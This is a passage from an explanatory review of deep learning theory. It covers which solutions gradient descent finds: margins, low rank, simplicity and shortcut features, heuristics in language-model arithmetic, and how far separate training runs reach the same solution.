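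At a density of 1.8, close to the highest at which gradient descent could still fit all the data, the solutions it found lay on what the researchers describe as spikes. A sampler that started from one of them at low temperature stayed trapped nearby. The researchers then steered pairs of samples towards each other and found winding paths of low loss that joined the spikes through a narrow central region. Gradient descent didn't end up in this better-connected region, where solutions had lower loss and resembled one another much more closely (a cosine similarity of about 0.90, compared with 0.6 between gradient-descent solutions).

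At a density of 0.2 (five weights per pattern), the sampler moved freely. At the lowest temperatures, the loss no longer rose along the straight line between two sampled solutions. Large networks usually have many more weights than examples, so this case is closer to ordinary practice. Early experiments with real data gave similar results. But the network was small. The sampler also targeted the loss that gradient descent minimises, so its samples are not the uniform draws that define typical solutions in the perceptron theorems.

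In deeper networks, isolated solutions may be rare. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review experiments that found curved paths of low loss between separately trained networks. They also cite a proof that in sufficiently wide networks with units such as ReLU, all the parameter settings with the lowest possible loss form one connected set. The trained solutions may still be atypical, because a connected set can have narrow parts that training tends to reach and a random draw would miss.

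### When the labels follow a rule

With random labels there is no rule to learn, so no solution can generalise better than another. Abbe and colleagues point out that when a teacher perceptron supplies the labels, any algorithm that fits the data generalises perfectly if only the teacher's weights fit. If many settings of the weights fit, how well the algorithm generalises depends on which one it finds. They add that in the symmetric perceptron below capacity, building in a teacher's solution makes little difference to the set of solutions, and exponentially many others remain.

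Baldassi and colleagues tested how much the preference matters. A teacher labelled the data at zero margin, and students with continuous weights learned from that data at a negative margin, which constrained them only loosely, before being tested at zero margin. The algorithm that seeks dense regions generalised well even when the training margin was very negative. Results for SGD depended on how its loss was scaled, and results for simulated annealing, a gradual random search, depended on how quickly its randomness was reduced. The version with binary weights behaved similarly.

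In this experiment, the atypical solutions in wide regions were also the ones that predicted well. Gradient-trained networks also beat the typical interpolator in the experiments with binary image classifiers, which fits this pattern. However, those experiments didn't measure how many other solutions lay near the trained networks.

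## Does gradient descent head for the simplest solution?

If gradient training finds solutions that random draws miss, it may be optimising a quantity besides fit. In a few simple models, mathematicians have identified that quantity exactly.

### Small weights and wide margins

For the cubic, gradient descent from zero reached the interpolator with the smallest sum of squared weights. The same happens in any model that is linear in its weights if the loss is squared error, because gradient descent then finds the solution closest to where it starts. Suppose there are two weights and one training example, which requires

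w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

From (0, 0), the weights move straight to (1, 2), at right angles to the line of solutions, which also contains (3, 1) and (5, 0). Here, gradient descent minimises the distance from the starting weights, which is the same as the size of the weights only if training starts from zero.

Classification is different because the usual loss, the logistic loss, never reaches zero. Higher scores for the correct labels always lower it further, so the weights keep growing. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that if a linear classifier can get every training example right, the direction of the weights still converges to the one with the widest margin. The margin is the lowest score on any training example divided by the length of the weight vector.

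We can follow this exactly in a small case. Suppose two examples have scores of 2w₁ and w₂, and both scores should be positive. Let the loss be the sum of e^(−score) over the examples, which behaves like the logistic loss when scores are high. With infinitely small steps from zero, after training for a time t,

w₁ = ½ ln(1 + 4t) and w₂ = ln(1 + t).

| Training time | Loss | w₂/w₁ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
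| 10 | 0.12 | 1.29 | 0.791 |
| 1,000 | 0.00125 | 1.67 | 0.857 |
| 1 million | 1.25 × 10^−6 | 1.82 | 0.876 |
| 1 trillion | 1.25 × 10^−12 | 1.90 | 0.885 |
| Limit | 0 | 2 | 0.894 |

The margin widens because each example pulls on the weights in proportion to e^(−score). For inputs of the same size, an example whose score is lower by 5 pulls about 150 times harder, so training mostly raises the lowest scores. But this happens very slowly. Although both examples are classified correctly from the start, the margin is still 1% below its limit after a trillion units of time.

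Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow change helps explain why it can be useful to keep training after the training error reaches zero. Peleg and Hein saw such a benefit when they applied SGD to networks found by guess and check. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* notes that standard theorems guarantee good generalisation when the margin is large.

The result holds under some changes to training but not others. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends it to step sizes large enough to make the loss rise and fall during training. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves it for linear networks of any depth and a large family of loss functions, but shows that it fails if the loss falls too slowly as scores rise. So even for a linear classifier, the quantity that training optimises depends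 on the loss function.

### From small weights to low rank

The solution that gradient descent reaches also depends on how we write the weights. Suppose the model for w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 stores each weight as a square, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and we run gradient descent on u₁ and u₂. Each weight then grows at a rate proportional to its current size. If both weights start at one millionth, training ends with w₁ at about 0.0016 and w₂ at about 2.5. This is almost exactly the solution with the smallest *sum* of weights, (0, 2.5), whereas (1, 2) has the smallest sum of squares. The model can express the same functions as before, apart from those with negative weights, but training selects a different one.

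Something similar happens in matrix factorisation, the simplified model in which guess and check fails at large width. Any matrix can be split into rank-one pieces, each with a strength called a singular value, and the number of pieces is the rank. According to *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024), Gunasekar and colleagues proved in 2017 for a special case that gradient descent from tiny weights finds the fit with the smallest sum of singular values, and they conjectured that this holds in general.

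Li, Luo and Lyu (2020) constructed counterexamples in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*. They argue that, for products of two weight matrices, gradient descent from very small initial weights instead follows a greedy procedure. It first finds the best fit of rank one, then moves to rank two if that can lower the loss further, and so on.

This order comes from the growth rates. In a product of two matrices, when we observe the whole target matrix, the learned strength s of a piece with true strength σ grows at the rate 2s(σ − s). Suppose the target has one piece of strength 10 and another of strength 1. If both learned strengths start at one millionth, the strong piece is 99% learned at time 1.04, when the weak one has reached only 0.000008. If both start at 0.1, the weak piece is already 22% learned by the time the strong one reaches 99%. Tiny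 starting weights separate the steps much more clearly. Li and colleagues show that the starting size matters much less when the product has three or more matrices.

A preference for low rank can conflict with a preference for small weights. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020) shows that gradient descent can drive every norm (every standard measure of a matrix's overall size) towards infinity while bringing the matrix closer to low rank. Consider a 2-by-2 matrix with three known entries:

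| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | x (unknown) | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

Setting x = 0 gives a fit with small norms. But suppose both weight matrices start as the same small multiple of the identity matrix. They remain transposes of each other throughout training, so their product can't have a negative determinant. This means x times the bottom-right entry must be at least the square of the top-right entry. Once the bottom-right entry has fallen to 0.01 and the top-right entry is close to 1, x must be about 100 or more. As the fit improves, x grows without limit. One singular value grows with it while the other shrinks towards zero, so the matrix gets closer to rank one.

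Weights can also grow without limit in ordinary small networks. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, trained networks to reproduce numerical functions, starting from standard random weights. Training often entered a long, nearly flat channel in which the incoming weights of two units became almost equal while their outgoing weights grew in opposite directions. For instance, outgoing weights of 50 and −50 on two units whose inputs differ by 0.02 approximate the slope of the activation function. Halving the difference improves the approximation but requires outgoing weights twice as large. The experiment shows that training doesn't keep weights small in general, but because the larger weights lower the training loss here, it doesn't show which of several perfect fits gradient descent would reach.

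### Margins in modular addition

The question can be tested on a network that has learned a compact rule for modular addition. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) does this. The network converts each number to an angle and adds the angles, so its score for a candidate answer is highest when the candidate's angle matches the sum. On a single circle, neighbouring answers score almost as well as the correct one. The network widens the gap by combining five circles, on which the numbers go round at different speeds, or frequencies.

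A preference for wide margins would favour using several circles. For addition modulo 97, suppose an answer that is wrong by d scores cos(2πkd/97) on a circle of frequency k. On any one circle, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.9979, so the margin is 0.0021. If we spread the same total strength evenly over all 48 possible frequencies, the correct answer still scores 1 but every wrong answer scores −1/96, so the margin is 1.01, about 480 times as wide. No other division of the strength gives a wider margin, because the average gap between the correct answer and the 96 wrong ones is the same for every division, and the smallest gap can't exceed the average.

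So for scores of this form, the widest margin requires all 48 frequencies, and a network that uses five has not reached it. Training could still be moving towards it very slowly, as in the linear case. The calculation also measures the size of a solution by the total strength of its circles, which could differ from the size of a real network's weights. Training might therefore favour either a simpler mechanism with fewer frequencies or a wider margin with more.

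### Learning simple features first

Gradient descent can pass through simple solutions without ending at one. In matrix factorisation with a full-rank target, it passes through low-rank approximations but ends at full rank if the data determine the whole matrix. Networks trained on random labels end up memorising them, whatever they learn first. The order of learning matters most if training stops early, or if a simple feature fits the data so well that nothing is left to learn.

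*Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments in which Kalimeris and colleagues found that, early in training, a linear classifier could explain most of what a nonlinear network had learned. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) points to similar results for other kinds of simplicity, including a tendency to learn smooth patterns before rapidly varying ones.

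Learning can then stop at a shortcut, a feature that predicts the training labels but not the labels in other settings. With the logistic loss, an example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 minus the probability the network gives to the correct label, so the effect becomes 50 times weaker when that probability rises from 50% to 99%. Suppose a patch of colour reveals the label of every training image. Once the network has learned to use the colour, the images have almost no effect on the weights that would make it learn the shapes as well. If the colour is misleading in 5% of the images, those images still have a strong effect, and the network has to learn the shapes or memorise the exceptions.

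This can lead to narrower margins. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, also described in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, one input could separate the classes with a single threshold, while another required several bands. Networks relied on the first input even when the second offered a wider margin. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) proves a related result for two-layer ReLU networks and artificial clusters of data. Gradient descent finds a straight boundary whose margin is narrower than it could be, whereas Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, finds a curved boundary closer to the best possible one. So the theorem about linear classifiers doesn't reliably predict which features a nonlinear network will use.

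The order of learning also depends on the optimiser. The optimiser Muon changes each weight matrix by a similar amount in every direction. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds that in simple matrix factorisation, Muon learns all the rank-one pieces at the same time if every step uses the whole dataset. With small batches, noise affects the weak pieces more, so Muon learns the strong ones first.

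*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) tested the consequences on handwritten digits with an added pixel that helped reveal the label. When the pixel was faint, SGD learned to read the digits better than Muon did. When it was bright, SGD relied on the pixel and Muon did better. Learning the dominant feature first therefore helps only when that feature is the useful one. The best strength for the bias also depends on the task. In CLIP, Chang and colleagues found that a stronger preference for simplicity went with better results on unfamiliar kinds of images but less resistance to images deliberately altered to cause errors.

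### Solutions that SGD can't stay at

A different theory concerns which solutions SGD can converge to. In *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, Chang and Khanna (2025) argue that solutions in which many examples rely on the same features are more stable than solutions that memorise each example separately.

A calculation with squared error and batches of one example shows how this can happen. Suppose the weights are slightly off a solution. Let h be the curvature of one example's loss, which measures how steeply that loss rises as the weights move away from the solution. A step of size η on that example multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh, so the displacement shrinks only if η is below 2/h.

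In a memorising solution for n examples, each example's loss has curvature h in its own direction, so the average curvature in that direction is only h/n. In a solution with one shared feature, all the losses curve in the same direction and the average is h. So if two solutions have the same average curvature, the largest stable step size is n times larger for the shared one, or 1,000 times larger with 1,000 examples.

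This explains how SGD could leave a memorising solution even if that solution fits the training data perfectly. It doesn't show that SGD will reach a shared solution, and the calculation only holds close to a solution. The advantage also disappears when each step uses the whole dataset, because the limit then depends only on the average curvature. Full-batch gradient descent usually beat SGD in Pakman's experiments, so this mechanism can't be the main reason that gradient training outperformed random draws there.

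### Bits for the model and bits for the errors

A preference for simple features has to give way at some point, or networks would never learn complex ones. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a rule for when this happens. As in the code that Urdshals and colleagues used, a sender transmits a model and then the information needed to correct its predictions, here for the labels of N training examples. The total is

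(bits for the model) + N × (average bits per label, given the model).

According to the proposal, a network learns the features that make this total smallest. The model's part of the total doesn't depend on N, so simple features give the smallest total when data are scarce, and more predictive ones do as data accumulate.

Suppose a network could rely on colour, which predicts 75% of labels and takes 100 bits to describe, or on the shapes of digits, which predict 85% and take 3,000 bits. It could also memorise watermarks that, together with the colour, reveal every label but take 20,000 bits to describe. Specifying the labels takes a further 0.811 bits per label on average if the network uses colour alone, and 0.610 if it uses shapes.

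| Training examples | Total with colour | Total with digits | Total with watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | **4,156** | 6,049 | 20,000 |
| 20,000 | 16,326 | **15,197** | 20,000 |
| 50,000 | 40,664 | 33,492 | **20,000** |

The lowest total in each row is in bold. The best choice switches from colour to digits at about 14,400 examples, and from digits to watermarks at about 27,900. If the digits are the only feature that still works in a new setting, more data helps up to a point and then hurts.

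Marty and colleagues tested the idea with images much like these. A network had to say whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. The images came from two environments. In one, high digits were usually red and low digits green, and in the other the colours were reversed. A column of pixels at the edge of each image contained a watermark from a list specific to its environment. To use the watermarks, the network had to memorise both lists, each with up to 100 patterns.

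The experiments covered two kinds of choice. In one, the images had no watermarks and three quarters of them came from the same environment, so colour alone predicted the label 75% of the time. In the other, the environments were equally common, which made colour useless without the watermark, and the researchers flipped 15% of the labels so that they didn't match the digits.

They then trained networks with two hidden layers on datasets of many sizes. They measured how much a network relied on a feature by shuffling that feature among the test images and seeing how far accuracy fell. As predicted, the networks moved from colour to digits as the data grew in one set of experiments, and from digits to watermarks in the other. Longer lists of watermarks delayed the switch to watermarks, and making colour less reliable made the switch to digits happen earlier. Across all the configurations,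 the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

Because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, the researchers estimated the model's complexity by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative. They counted the extra bits the networks needed to predict new labels before learning that feature. This method affects what we can conclude, because a feature is "simple" by this measure if the network learns it from few examples.

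The result therefore shows that how easily a network learns each feature separately helps predict which one it will use when several are available. This is informative because the result could have been different, but it doesn't show that networks favour short programs in general. The experiment also used small networks and features that the researchers could cleanly separate. Since the theory describes a trade-off between errors and complexity, it doesn't predict which solution training selects when several fit the data perfectly.

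### Collections of heuristics

Some networks predict well without finding the short rule behind their data. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, including two versions of Llama 3, answer short arithmetic questions such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced each unit's activity with its activity on a different question and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 units in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

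Many of these units responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and slightly raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when a number in the question fell within a certain range. The researchers matched 91% of the most important units to such a pattern. No single unit computed the answer, but together they usually gave the correct number the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". In the model whose training they traced, it was the main mechanism from early on, so it didn't replace an earlier algorithm.

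The network doesn't add numbers the way a short program would, but it doesn't use a lookup table either. About half a million additions of two whole numbers have a result of 1,000 or less, and the researchers needed only about 3,200 units for each operation. A network has to produce the answer in a fixed number of layers, so many simple detectors working in parallel could take fewer resources than an algorithm that carries digits one at a time.

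Other researchers find signs of an algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reviews evidence that some language models place numbers on circles or spirals and add them by rotation, much as the small transformers do in modular addition. The two mechanisms could also coexist. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that several strategies work when models learn addition from scratch with each number as a single token, and that the internal representation that emerges varies with the optimiser. If one of these strategies is the simplest, training doesn't reliably find it.

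### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a case with a well-known short rule, Newton's law of gravity. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance, but the search returned a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. When the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

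They found something similar in Othello, a board game. Models that almost always predicted legal moves did poorly on new tasks that depended on the position of the pieces. The models often treated different positions as the same if the same moves were legal in both. This shortcut doesn't hurt performance on the original task, because predicting legal moves doesn't require knowing the whole board.

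*From Kepler to Newton*, a reply by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), argues that much of the failure on orbits came from the way Vafa and colleagues presented the data. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so it had to learn that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, added noise during training to make the models robust to small errors, and varied how many past positions the models could use.

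| Past positions available | Accuracy of forces read from the network (R²) | Accuracy of orbit shapes read from the network (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

When the network received 100 past positions of the planet, its internal activity encoded the planet's elliptical orbit, as in Kepler's description, but when it received only two, it encoded the gravitational force, as in Newton's. Both are compact rules, so transformers can learn such a rule when the inputs and architecture suit it. However, Newton's law emerged only after the researchers restricted the network to the shorter history, and networks with more history predicted more accurately. Liu and colleagues also tested whether forces could be read from the network's activity, which is an easier test than testing whether the network can apply Newton's law to a new task.

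The reply weakens the case that gradient descent prefers heuristics to physical laws. But changing the inputs changed which law the network encoded, so the reply doesn't support the view that gradient descent finds the shortest law whatever the architecture.

### Identical pictures with different internals

Two networks can compute the same function even though one is much tidier inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw a picture by taking each pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. One network, which draws a nearly symmetric skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones should have offspring. The researchers trained another network with the same architecture to draw the same skull, using SGD from random weights.

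The two pictures look identical, but the networks produce them differently. Because every input is a point in the picture, each unit's activity can be shown as an image. In the evolved network, most of these images are symmetric, and separate units correspond to features such as the mouth and the eyes. In the SGD network, they are irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the final layer. Changing one weight in the evolved network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the SGD network distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast in two other pictures and in networks with ReLU units.

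This is evidence that SGD doesn't find the simplest internal mechanism for a given function, but not evidence against a preference for simple functions, since the functions are nearly the same. The comparison is limited because the evolved network grew from simpler networks that drew other pictures, while SGD had to copy one finished picture. Kumar and colleagues say that other ways of using SGD might avoid the problem. They also report some signs of it in language models. For example, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers all three times, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. Such errors are consistent with separate mechanisms for the same task, but they could have other causes.

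A follow-up paper, *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), shows that gradient descent can find more regular internals if the loss favours them. It adds a second, smaller network that compresses and reconstructs the activity of the main network's units. Poor reconstruction adds a penalty to the main network's loss, which favours regular patterns. With this penalty, a network trained to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular internals.

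They also tried the method on division modulo 97, a task that shows grokking. With an ordinary penalty on large weights, one transformer fitted its training data in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve new problems. Adding the new penalty made generalisation faster, with a median speed-up of about 12-fold across eight runs. Without any penalty on large weights, the speed-up was more than 100-fold. Sheppard and colleagues note that other researchers have seen grokking while the weights were growing, so shrinking weights can't fully explain it. The large speed-ups suggest that training on the ordinary loss was not already heading quickly for the most regular solution.

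### Which quantity does training minimise?

| Setting | What gradient training favours | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, squared error | The fit closest to the starting weights | Proof |
| Linear classifier, logistic loss, separable data | The widest margin, approached very slowly | Proof |
| Matrix factorisation from tiny weights | Low rank, with strong pieces learned first | Proofs under further assumptions |
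| Small image networks with competing features | Features that are cheap to learn for the accuracy they add | One set of experiments |
| Language models doing arithmetic | No established measure | Conflicting studies of mechanisms |

No single measure of simplicity covers all these cases. A low-rank solution can require large weights, a nonlinear network can learn an easier feature even when that gives a smaller margin, and a network with complicated internals can compute a simple function. In the solvable models, the quantity that training minimises depends on the starting weights, the loss and the way the model stores its weights. We therefore can't use a theorem about one of these models to predict what a large network will learn unless we know which of the theorem's conditions also hold for that network.

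For larger networks, ease of learning is the most promising candidate, because it reflects the architecture and optimiser. It also explains the shortcuts and may explain the heuristics, which can be easy for a network to learn even when a shorter program exists. But if "simple" just means "what the network learned", the claim that networks learn simple solutions is circular and can't be wrong. Marty and colleagues avoided this by separately measuring how hard each feature was to learn before predicting which one a network would use. Nobody has yet measured this for a large language model, where the competing features are mostly unknown and each estimate would require many training runs.

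## Do separate training runs reach the same solution?

Researchers can test whether separate runs reach the same solution by training one architecture on one dataset many times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and usually the order of the examples. They then compare the trained networks, ideally on inputs where solutions that fit the training data can give different outputs. This test works even for networks far too large for guess and check.

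If training always returned the best solution, separate runs would agree. If it instead drew a solution at random from the posterior, each function's share of the runs would match its posterior probability. Training could also be path dependent, meaning that the final model's behaviour is sensitive to details of the run, such as the seed or the order of the data. A random draw also depends on the seed, so seed sensitivity isn't evidence against the posterior. Stronger evidence would be if changing the step size or briefly interfering with training changed each function's share of the runs.

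Agreement between runs doesn't show whether training selects the best solution or draws one at random, because one function may have nearly all of the posterior probability. If that function had 95% of the probability, ten random draws would all return it about 60% of the time. If ten runs agree, they show with 95% confidence only that more than 74% of runs reach the same function. If fifty runs agree, that figure rises to 94%.

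Disagreement between runs is also ambiguous. When SGD trains the cubic from random coefficients, the seed alone determines which curve it returns, but across seeds the curves appear with exactly their posterior probabilities.

### High and low path dependence

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have described two extremes. One is high path dependence, in which the features a network learns early shape everything it learns later. An early feature can lower the loss so much that competing features get almost no gradient, as with the colour shortcut in the previous section. We could then learn a lot about the finished network by testing it halfway through training, and small early interventions could change the result. We would have to follow training stage by stage to predict the outcome.

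If training has low path dependence, later learning replaces early mechanisms, and different orders of learning lead to the same solution. The prior and the data would then be enough to predict that solution. This account treats variation between seeds, sensitivity to small changes in the set-up and the survival of early mechanisms as parts of one tendency, but nobody has shown that they occur together.

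One objection is that comparing random seeds can miss other solutions that training could reach. Suppose that all but one in 10^15 random starting points lead to the same solution. No feasible number of runs would find the alternative, but singling it out takes only about 50 bits of information, and a simple deliberate change to training can supply that much. In a small demonstration, an experimenter trained a two-layer network, 500 units wide, on toy data with a penalty on large weights, then removed the penalty after about 100 steps. The network ended with a different boundary between the classes than it did when trained without the penalty, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 steps.

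The reply is that the path makes no practical difference if ordinary training almost never follows it. The dispute is partly about words. Experiments that vary only the seed measure how consistent one training procedure is, but two companies that train similar models will differ in much more than the seed.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) ran the best-known early experiment, reported in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They took BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large body of text, and trained 100 copies of it further to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

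On new examples similar to the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two of them gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average, compared with about 72% if their errors had been independent. McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the models used grammar or only looked for shared words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences use the same words. On pairs like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

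The models were fairly consistent on five of the six main categories in this harder test. They differed mostly on the sixth, where relying on word overlap gives the wrong answer. Relying on overlap seldom gave wrong answers on the training data. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later found that models that used grammar and models that relied on overlap lay in separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

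In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. They distinguish this from cases where the wrong behaviour improves performance on the training data. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. Those marks help to predict the diagnosis, so we would expect every run to learn to use them. When the procedure is underspecified, the flaw varies from run to run, and a model without it would score just as well.

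D'Amour and colleagues looked for such variation with stress tests, which evaluate a model on specially chosen inputs. They found it in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, including between models that differed only in their random seed.

Some of the apparent variation between runs comes from the test set, because two models with equal accuracy on all possible inputs can still score differently on a finite sample. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this sampling effect from real differences between runs for two sizes of BERT, each fine-tuned 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's measured error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of its true error rate was 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. Sampling therefore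 accounts for about 93% of the variance in the smaller model but only about 14% in the larger one, and it can't plausibly explain a range from 0% to 66%.

### Repeating the whole of pretraining

All of McCoy's models shared the same pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from general text. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated pretraining itself. They released 45 new runs of the Pythia language models, bringing the total to ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The seeds changed both the starting weights and how the training text was divided into batches.

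Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent between seeds, except in two runs of the largest model, both of which had sudden spikes in the loss. Individual answers were less consistent. van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 training steps, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If chance agreement is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer about 62% of the time. These models are small and often wrong, so many of the disagreements may be unstable guesses rather than signs of different rules.

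Separate runs can go through the same stages of learning but differ in the details. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines nine of the runs with 160 million weights on a test in which a name appears twice. Three had a different seed, three a different data order and three different starting weights. All nine scored below chance for a time. Accuracy at the lowest point averaged 27.7%, but it was 14.7% in one run and 36.3% in another.

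Seeds can also change what researchers conclude about a training method. Several groups have trained language models on artificial sequences, such as matching brackets, before natural language. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), three runs of the same set-up sometimes differed in whether this sped up or slowed later learning. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports steadier results across three seeds. The average score without the artificial data was between 54.0 and 54.5, and adding it raised the score by 1.7 to 1.9 points. On a grammar test, however, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9.

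For larger models, repeated runs are rare and mostly cover later stages of training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs that fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights to reason in Greek. All three resulting models always reasoned in Greek, at similar length, but the share of responses without an answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. Comparing only language or length would have missed this difference.

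### Runs that split between two rules

The clearest evidence against a single best solution comes from tasks where two known rules fit the training data. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (*Sometimes I am a Tree*, 2024) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", English grammar gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A cruder rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules gave the right answer for every question in the training data.

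The networks also learned to copy statements, and the researchers varied which statements the networks saw. They trained 50 networks on each version of the data, each from a different random seed. Every network scored 100% on new sentences of the kind it had trained on. When the data contained no statements with a clause in the middle, as in the unicorn example, all 50 failed to learn the grammatical rule. When all the copied statements had such clauses, the networks strongly favoured the grammatical rule.

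Runs trained on mixed data reached different solutions. When about 10% of the copied statements had the simpler structure, the runs that stabilised scored near either 100% or 0% on the sentences that separate the rules. Others kept switching, so their final score depended on when training stopped. The outcome also depended on how many sentence structures the copied statements included. The networks memorised patterns with fewer than five structures, trained unstably with about 5 to 20, and reliably learned the grammatical rule with at least 50.

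For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models on the same task with 80 seeds per setting. Both clusters appeared when the share of statements favouring the grammatical rule was 10%, 90% or even 100%. If training always selected the simplest or most probable function, the seeds could split only if two functions tied, and a tie is unlikely to persist across such different data. The results fit a random draw better, since the data changed the odds of each rule. But nobody has measured the posterior probabilities of the two rules, so we can't tell whether the odds match those probabilities.

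Separate training runs can differ more in larger networks, even though each network applies a rule more consistently. When 90% of the statements favoured the grammatical rule, most networks with three layers applied neither rule consistently, so their scores clustered around 70% and only a few reached 100%. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

The opposite happened with Qwen2.5, a family of language models. Zhao and colleagues replaced the weights in some of the final layers with random ones and continued training on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions, again with 80 seeds. When questions made up 10% of the data, the models with half a billion weights split into a group that scored near 0%, because they didn't answer in the required format, and a group that scored 25% or more. The models with 1.5 billion weights all scored around the level of guessing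 (25%) or higher. The distribution of training loss across seeds had a single smooth peak, so the two groups couldn't be seen in it.

### One changed weight

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when training runs diverge. They copied a network partway through training, changed one copy slightly and trained both on identical batches, with all other sources of randomness removed. They then measured the barrier between the two networks, which is the largest rise in loss along the straight line from one set of weights to the other.

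Changing a single weight near the start of training was enough to send copies of a network into different basins, but the same change later in training was not. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same pattern. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than networks with random weights, although Kwok and colleagues found that further pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

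This supports the view that early training matters most, at least in determining which basin a network reaches. But networks in different basins can compute the same function, for example if they have the same units in a different order. Extreme sensitivity to small changes is also compatible with a random draw. A tiny change in how we throw a die can change the number we roll, but each number still comes up about one time in six.

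### Changes that the posterior ignores

A stronger test is to change something that doesn't affect the posterior and see whether the results shift on average. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* does this by multiplying the starting weights of a nine-layer image network by different constants. The network rescales the signals in every layer, so multiplying a layer's weights by a constant should barely change the function the network computes. The prior over functions should therefore be about the same at every scale.

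SGD with small steps and batches of 128 CIFAR-10 photographs fitted over 99.5% of the training labels at every scale of starting weights. But average test accuracy over ten seeds fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data hardly changed this.

| Training method, batches of 128 | Gap in test accuracy between starting scales |
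|---|---|
| SGD, step size 0.001 | 26.5 points |
| SGD, step size 0.01 | 23.8 points |
| SGD, step size 0.1 | 8.1 points |
| Adam, step size 0.001 | 4.3 points |
| SGD, step size 0.01, with a penalty on large weights | 0.3 points |
| Well-tuned standard SGD | 0.0 points |

The top row is strong evidence of path dependence, because sampling from the posterior would have given nearly the same accuracy at every scale. The bottom row shows that engineers can remove this kind of path dependence, at least as measured by accuracy. The well-tuned method also reached the highest accuracy, 94.2%.

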